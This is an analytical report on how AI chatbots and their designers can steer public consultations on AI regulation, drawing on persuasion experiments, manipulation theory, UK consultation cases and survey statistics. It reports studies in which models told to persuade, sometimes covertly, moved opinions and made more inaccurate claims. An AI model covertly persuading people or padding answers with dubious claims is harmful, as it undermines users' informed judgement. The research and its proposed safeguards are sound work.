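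The feminism experiment is a cleaner test because only the instruction varied. Telling GPT-4o to maintain a position it already leaned towards increased its effect from 0.37 to 0.96 points. The opposite instruction reversed the direction of the effect, although Frantzi and colleagues had not told the model to persuade anybody. GPT-4o argued less openly for the position it did not lean towards. When it argued for that position and users disagreed, it responded to their reasons in 24.5% of conversations, compared with 82.7% when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. These results come from one topic and a model that OpenAI has since retired.

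Instructions to persuade also affect accuracy. In the most persuasive set-ups in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. The number of claims mattered more than the errors, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Telling one model to make up information produced more false claims but no more persuasion, so the errors don't seem to be what persuaded people.

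Persuasion can also affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers told models to get participants to sign real British petitions without revealing this aim.

Models that look interchangeable by default may also differ more when a designer tells them to persuade. Two versions of GPT-4o of similar size, which OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

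### A chatbot that gives background in a consultation

A ministry could let participants ask a chatbot about the proposed rule on approving AI models before they answer, which might help them. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a voting-advice chatbot tended to agree that they understood the political landscape better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. These ratings were self-reported, however, and people who already liked AI reported the largest gains.

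Covert persuasion is hard in everyday life because the subject rarely comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue against users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot had raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations. Participants in a consultation lack this protection, because they have all come to discuss the ministry's topic.

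Another test in the same study is closer to a consultation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present a balanced account or to take a more positive view. The positive instruction moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. On a policy that divides people roughly evenly, a shift of 0.168 would change support by about seven percentage points. Brodeur and colleagues and Battiston and colleagues found smaller effects on views about regulation from short texts about AI. In a much smaller experiment, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one.

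A ministry would therefore need to check the chatbot's instructions as carefully as its briefing. Telling it to "explain the arguments about approval" would prompt it to give the opposing case, while telling it to "explain why the government is considering approval" would not. Leaving the instruction out would not make the chatbot neutral, since GPT-4o moved opinion on feminism without one. A model told to be helpful and informative will also supply many facts, the technique that worked best for models trying to persuade. If most of those facts concern accidents, they could raise support for approval much as a campaign would, even if they are accurate.

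*AI-Voyager* (2026) offers one alternative, a system in which people exploring AI bills can question a chatbot that cites policy documents and choose among several generated perspectives. This lets them see that a bill looks different to different groups, although the designer still decides which perspectives to include. Organisers could also warn participants that a chatbot may influence them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection from a model trying to change their minds. A ministry would need to check that its warning did not also make people distrust accurate answers.

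Private chatbot conversations are a poor substitute for discussion with other participants. If the ministry replaced its 150 group discussion places with individual chatbot sessions, average support for approval might move in the same direction as it would in the groups. But participants would not hear from a software developer who fears the cost or a nurse who wants safer tools, and supporters and opponents might remain as far apart as they began.

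## How a tool designer could steer a consultation, and how it would be detected

When a ministry uses one program to brief participants, question them and summarise their answers, the person who sets it up has a lot of influence. That person may use the influence deliberately, openly or without noticing, and participants can see almost the same text in each case. Measuring how far the text moved opinion is therefore not enough to show whether anyone did something wrong.

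### When steering becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. On this account, a leaflet that openly promotes a policy is normally persuasion, however one-sided it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect. The switch from "lives saved" to "deaths" in the disease problem would probably be manipulative by his definition, because it changes people's choices without giving them a reason.

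Sunstein's test is harder to apply to emphasis frames, because a story about an unapproved AI system that shuts down a hospital network gives readers a reason to support requiring approval. The philosopher Moti Gorin argues that people can manipulate others with good reasons, if they choose those reasons for their effect and do not care whether they are good.

Philosophers also dispute how much intent matters. Marcia Baron thinks people can manipulate others without intending to, if they want a particular result and are reckless about how they get it. Michael Klenk thinks the defining trait of a manipulator is carelessness about whether an influence helps people see the reasons they have.

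Intent and concealment are practical tests for manipulation because prompts, drafts and emails can show what a designer meant and what they hid, whereas no document shows whether a sentence bypassed a reader's reasoning.

### Control of the agenda

A designer can also steer by deciding what people discuss. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power includes the ability to keep an issue from coming up for decision. They were writing about local politics, but a designer exercises the same power by asking people how to license AI and never whether the public should own some of it.

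Even with a fixed list, the order of votes can decide the winner. Suppose a citizens' panel has three equal groups and three options.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Licensing | Retraining | Public access |
| B | Retraining | Public access | Licensing |
| C | Public access | Licensing | Retraining |

Two thirds of a panel might prefer licensing to retraining, while two thirds prefer retraining to public access and two thirds prefer public access to licensing. If the facilitator holds a vote between two of the options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Michael Levine, a lawyer, and the economist Charles Plott reported in 1977 that they had tried something similar on a flying club that was choosing its aircraft, and had got the fleet they wanted by designing the agenda alone.

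Rating each proposal separately, as participants do in Stanford's deliberative polls, prevents this trick, but whoever writes the list still decides which proposals to include.

### Three designers and one set of scenarios

In the earlier example of Ana, scenarios with AI progress and rivalry between states as their axes favoured licensing, and those with a different pair favoured public access. Three hypothetical designers all publish the progress-and-rivalry set. Ben, who supports licensing, privately tried several pairs of axes and kept the one that favoured it. Carla asked a model for four scenarios and published them unread. David believes progress and rivalry matter most to the decision. He says so at the top of the page, lists the pairs he rejected, and warns that other axes might favour other policies.

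| Test | Ben | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to favour a policy | Yes | No | No, but he chose the focus |
| Hid the choice from participants | Yes | She did not know there was one | No |
| Gave participants reasons | Yes, chosen for their effect | Yes, but she did not check which | Yes, and he described what he left out |

Ben manipulates the consultation. He could correctly reply that any pair of axes favours some policy, but he chose his pair by looking at the result and would not want participants to know that.

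David passes the test of concealment, but his openness may not reduce the steering much. Participants learn that other scenarios exist but do not read them, so they still have no story in which only a few people share the gains from AI. Warnings have given people some protection from persuasive chatbots, but a warning about missing scenarios does not tell participants what is in them. David's disclosure mainly helps the minister and outside critics, who can give the result less weight.

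### A government that announced its preferred answer

From December 2024 to February 2025, the UK government held a consultation on how copyright law should treat the use of books, music and other works to train AI. It set out four options and stated that it preferred the third, which would let developers train on works unless the owners opted out.

In the section on policy options, the government first asked whether respondents agreed that the third option was the most likely to achieve the government's aims (the question is reproduced in BRAID 2025, the reply from a research programme on responsible AI). The government had written those aims itself, and one was to give developers easy access to large volumes of online content. A rule requiring a licence for every work would do badly on that aim almost by definition. The government also described the licensing option as "highly likely to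 make the UK significantly less competitive", and said it would use the responses to shape how it implemented "our proposed approach".

Critics objected to the consultation's framing. In a debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2025), the Earl of Clancarty told the House of Lords, "This is not about balance; it is about rights." London Freelance Branch's *UK government wants to give in to Google* complained that the government had presented opting out as "reserving your rights", although authors hold those rights automatically. The film director and peer Beeban Kidron called the consultation "fixed and inadequate", according to The Bookseller's *The time has come to hold the line on copyright*.

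If this was an attempt at steering, it failed. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses, most of which rejected the third option, and the government no longer prefers it. Many respondents worked in the creative industries and had an income to defend, and campaigners had given them template letters to copy. A random sample of citizens reading about AI licensing for the first time would lack the settled opinions and organised allies that help people resist a consultation's framing.

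### Whether the careless designer is to blame

Carla has a reasonable defence. She wanted no particular result, a careful designer might have chosen the same axes, and no one can write scenarios without some emphasis. She may even have thought a model would be fairer than she was. Treating her like Ben would also ignore the difference between a mistake and a plan, and if the ministry gave her one afternoon for the job, it shares the fault.

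The case against the designer rests on what her job requires, and a British ruling supports it. In 2007, after the High Court had ruled an earlier consultation unlawful, the government consulted the public on whether to let energy companies build new nuclear power stations. It said its preliminary view was that it should. It hired the research firm Opinion Leader to run discussions in nine places on one day in September.

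One handout in the government's nuclear consultation claimed that nuclear power was "substantially cheaper than wind generation". Greenpeace objected that the government's own figures from 2003 showed the opposite (*Government nuclear consultation reaches submission deadline*, 2007).

The Market Research Standards Board, which enforces the industry's code of conduct, investigated how Opinion Leader had prepared the materials. Environmental groups, the nuclear industry, trade unions and others saw early drafts three days before a workshop, then had four days to comment. They had five more days to comment on revised drafts, but never saw the final ones. Officials in the department that wanted the policy decided how to answer those last comments, and Opinion Leader approved the changes without seeing them all. The firm kept no record of who had changed what and why, and did not review the finished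 set.

The board found that Opinion Leader had broken a rule requiring researchers to take reasonable steps to avoid leading people towards an answer. It also judged some of the information misleading or unbalanced. The finding was about the steps the firm took and did not require showing that anyone meant to mislead. By that standard Carla is at fault, because she showed participants text that somebody else had written and that she had not checked.

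The comparison is weak in one respect. The board thought checks especially necessary because the client had already declared a view, and a model has no declared policy on licensing. But Carla could have known that models' default output leans to one side. GPT-4.1 mini listed almost nothing but risks when researchers assigned it no attitude, and GPT-4o moved people's opinions on feminism without being told to. Reading four short stories would have taken her less than half an hour. She is negligent, which is a lesser wrong than manipulation. If someone shows her the lean and she uses the same default again, her conduct will be much closer to Ben's.

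The nuclear case also shows that a late finding may change little. The ruling came in October 2008, over a year after the events, and the government kept its policy, according to Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*. Daily Research News Online's *Nuclear Bust-Up for MRS and Opinion Leader* (2008) reports that the firm rejected the ruling and called the Market Research Society "not competent to assess" the new techniques. Green's *Nuclear power consultation 'flawed'* reports that the board had dismissed four other grounds of complaint.

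### What official rules require

English courts require public bodies to consult while a proposal can still change, give enough information for an intelligent response, allow enough time and consider the answers conscientiously. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court applied these principles to a consultation by Haringey, a London council, on cutting help with council tax. The court held the consultation unlawful, partly because the council had not told residents about the alternatives it had rejected, such as raising the tax or using its reserves. A ministry that lists only the options it likes could therefore have its consultation ruled unlawful.

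The OECD's principles for citizens' assemblies go further, recommending that members be able to ask for more information and choose some of the speakers. But governments can ignore these recommendations.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act would have an odd effect on the three designers because it exempts text that a person has reviewed. Carla would have to disclose that a model wrote her scenarios because she reviewed nothing, but Ben, who read his carefully, would not have to if he took responsibility for them.

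Much of the official work on AI in consultations concerns what happens after people answer. The UK government's Consult tool sorts responses into themes, and policymakers choose which themes to use. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes sessions in which 144 people discussed the tool. When participants could pick up to three safeguards, 85% chose human oversight, and they wanted more of it for sensitive topics. Nesta, a research foundation, ran the sessions with the government team that built the tool, though outside experts reviewed the materials. Human oversight of the themes would not reveal a slant in the questions that produced the answers.

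### Testing the balance of the Maryland questionnaire

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to build balance into a survey. For its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 1,202 American adults answered a 20-minute questionnaire between 30 July and 7 August 2025. They read a briefing on AI's benefits and dangers, then a series of proposals. For most proposals, they rated arguments for and against before giving a final answer.

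The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits "experts from each side of the debate" with reviewing its text but does not name them. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the same procedure for an earlier version and changed the text in response to the experts' comments, but did not list the changes.

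In February 2026 the programme asked about most of the proposals again, using short questions with no briefing or arguments (Program for Public Consultation, *National Common Ground Surveys*, 2026). About 2,000 people answered each question.

| Proposal | Arguments for and against in 2025 | Support, August 2025 | Support, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before an AI program makes important decisions | 5 and 5 | 79% | 78% |
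| Government audits of programs already in use | None | 78% | 74% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 2 and 2 | 74% | Not asked |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) | 2 and 2 | 80% | 86% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 2 and 2 | 80% | 82% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 2 and 2 | 74% | 79% |

The two sets of results are close, but support for labels and for the treaty was five or six points lower among people who had read arguments, and chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. The comparison is rough because the programme did not assign people to the two surveys at random, and because the 2025 versions contained more detail, such as a United Nations agency with the right to inspect weapons.

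The simplest test of balance is to count the arguments, and the questionnaire has five for the testing proposal and five against. But respondents found the arguments for it more convincing. On average, 82% found an argument for the proposal convincing, while 63% found an argument against it convincing. The averages for "very convincing" were 41% and 21%.

This gap may exist because the case for testing is better, in which case an honest questionnaire ought to produce one. The writers may also have given that side better material. Two of the arguments for testing describe identifiable victims, such as people who lost wages and homes after a program wrongly accused them of benefit fraud, while none of the five opposing arguments does. One of the five includes the concession that "there will be some hiccups", which sounds like an opponent's summary of that position. An advocate of it might have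 described a patient whose tumour a delayed program would have caught, especially since the briefing mentions early detection of tumours as a benefit.

The introduction to the proposal also compares AI tests to drug tests, which most readers already accept, before the first opposing argument disputes the comparison. The argument in favour always comes first, but the last argument people read about testing is against it, so it's unclear which side the order helps.

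Opponents did supply some of the material. The first argument against testing cites the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF. The most convincing one, at 69%, is that federal officials could insert their political bias into the tests, and it cites a conservative campaign group.

None of this is likely to reverse the result. Support would have to fall by about 30 points to defeat the testing proposal, and in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, demand for intervention differed by only nine points between people who read optimistic texts about AI and people who read pessimistic ones. The imbalance would matter far more for a proposal with 52% support. The near-identical figure of 81% in 2024 doesn't prove that the text is fair, because a slanted questionnaire would give a similar result each time.

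The 2026 series illustrates agenda control more clearly. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in Colorado’s Battleground District?* (2026), the programme selected the questions because they had won support from both parties in its earlier surveys. It then announced agreement between the parties on 98 policies in one Colorado district. The programme states this rule openly, as David would, but a reader who sees only the headline will think Americans agree on more than the survey can show.

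### How many people it takes to detect steering

A comparison of two versions reveals steering only if enough people read each one. By convention, organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the test's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when no gap exists (the significance level). If support is *p*₁ under one version and *p*₂ under the other, the number needed for each is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

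The two conventions give the 7.85, which is (1.96 + 0.84)² with a little rounding. For support of 55% and 45%, n = 7.85 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390. Halving the gap roughly quadruples n.

| Comparison | People per version | Smallest gap that would show up reliably |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's 150 discussion participants, split in half | 75 | 23 points |
| Stanford's national poll on AI of 202 people, split in half | 101 | 20 points |
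| A survey of 780 | 390 | 10 points |
| A survey of 3,140 | 1,570 | 5 points |
| The ministry's 10,000 online respondents, split in half | 5,000 | 3 points |

A 202-person poll could thus detect only large shifts, such as the 19-point fall in support for a data-centre ban. Detecting a 5.5-point gap in support between two facilitators, the amount one charity lost in the facilitation experiment, would take about 1,300 people per facilitator.

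Discussion makes the problem worse, because answers from the same table are not independent. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a group and *ρ* measures how alike its members' answers are. With tables of ten and a modest *ρ* of 0.05, the divisor is 1.45. The 101 people count as about 70, and the smallest detectable gap rises to 24 points. With a *ρ* of 0.1, it rises to 27 points.

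That calculation assumes that everyone at a table reads the same version. Mixing versions at each table avoids the correction, but it also nearly closed the gap in Druckman and Nelson's experiment, so it could remove most of the effect the organisers want to measure. They can avoid this problem by asking the questions before the reading, after the reading and after the discussion. The second set of answers measures the steering in the text, and the third shows how much of it remains after the discussion.

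Asking people's views beforehand also makes the test more sensitive. If their first and second answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first removes about half of the random variation (0.7² = 0.49). The 202-person poll could then detect a gap of about 14 points. That is still large, so a ministry should test its texts on the online sample and use the discussions to learn why people hold their views.

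### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Randomly assigning participants to different versions of the material is the only common safeguard that measures steering directly, but it measures only the difference between those versions. A designer could write two scenario sets that both favour licensing, show that they give the same result, and present this as proof of neutrality. The test is more informative if opponents of licensing write one of the versions.

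Publishing the prompts and rejected drafts can reveal steering that a randomized test could easily miss. Suppose Ben generates 40 scenarios, tries each on 100 people, and uses the one that produces the most support. If the scenarios' true effects on support have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each trial has a sampling error of about 5 points, the best of the 40 will look roughly 13 points better than average. Its real advantage will be only about 3 points, and the rest will be luck. Detecting an advantage that small in the consultation itself would take over 4,000 people per version, but a published list of the 40 drafts and their scores would show how Ben chose the scenario.

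Publication relies on Ben to be honest about how many drafts he made. The ministry could require him to generate everything through an account that keeps a log. The Market Research Standards Board treated a record of changes as a necessary safeguard for much the same reason, since without one Opinion Leader could not judge the combined effect of many small edits. No experiment has shown that publication makes designers more careful, and publication does not help participants, who will have answered before any critic reads the files.

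Review by opponents catches errors, but organisers can weaken it by setting short deadlines and changing the text after the last review, as the nuclear case shows. The Maryland questionnaire suggests that even a review that seems to have gone well does not make the two sides equally persuasive. Opponents should therefore write their own arguments and approve the final text, and the organisers should publish any objection they reject. However, opponents may call a fair text biased because it weakens their case.

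Letting participants set the agenda is the best safeguard against the charge of agenda control, but few studies have tested how it affects results. Lay reviewers of a finished draft are less useful. Before the nuclear events, a citizens' advisory board met three times and 30 members of the public attended a trial run. The organisers had also asked the board to look for bias, but both groups mostly judged whether the material was easy to understand and use, and the misleading statements remained. Ordinary participants can readily point out that a question they care about is missing, but most don't know enough to spot a wrong cost figure.

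Many human facilitators partly cancel each other's slants, but several AI models would do so only to the extent that their slants are independent. If the slants of four models have a correlation of 0.6, averaging them leaves √(0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 4), or 84%, of the typical slant of one model. The models in *DeliberationBench* had similar effects on opinion, which suggests that the correlation may be high. All the models would also follow the same prompt, so averaging them would not reduce a slant in the designer's instructions.

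Canada's government used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to identify common themes in responses to a consultation on AI strategy, though not to write its questions. The consultation collected 64,600 responses to 26 questions in 30 days. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, accuses the government of leaving things out of its account of the results. Using models from four companies protects against the quirks of any one supplier, but an official could still choose which themes to publish.
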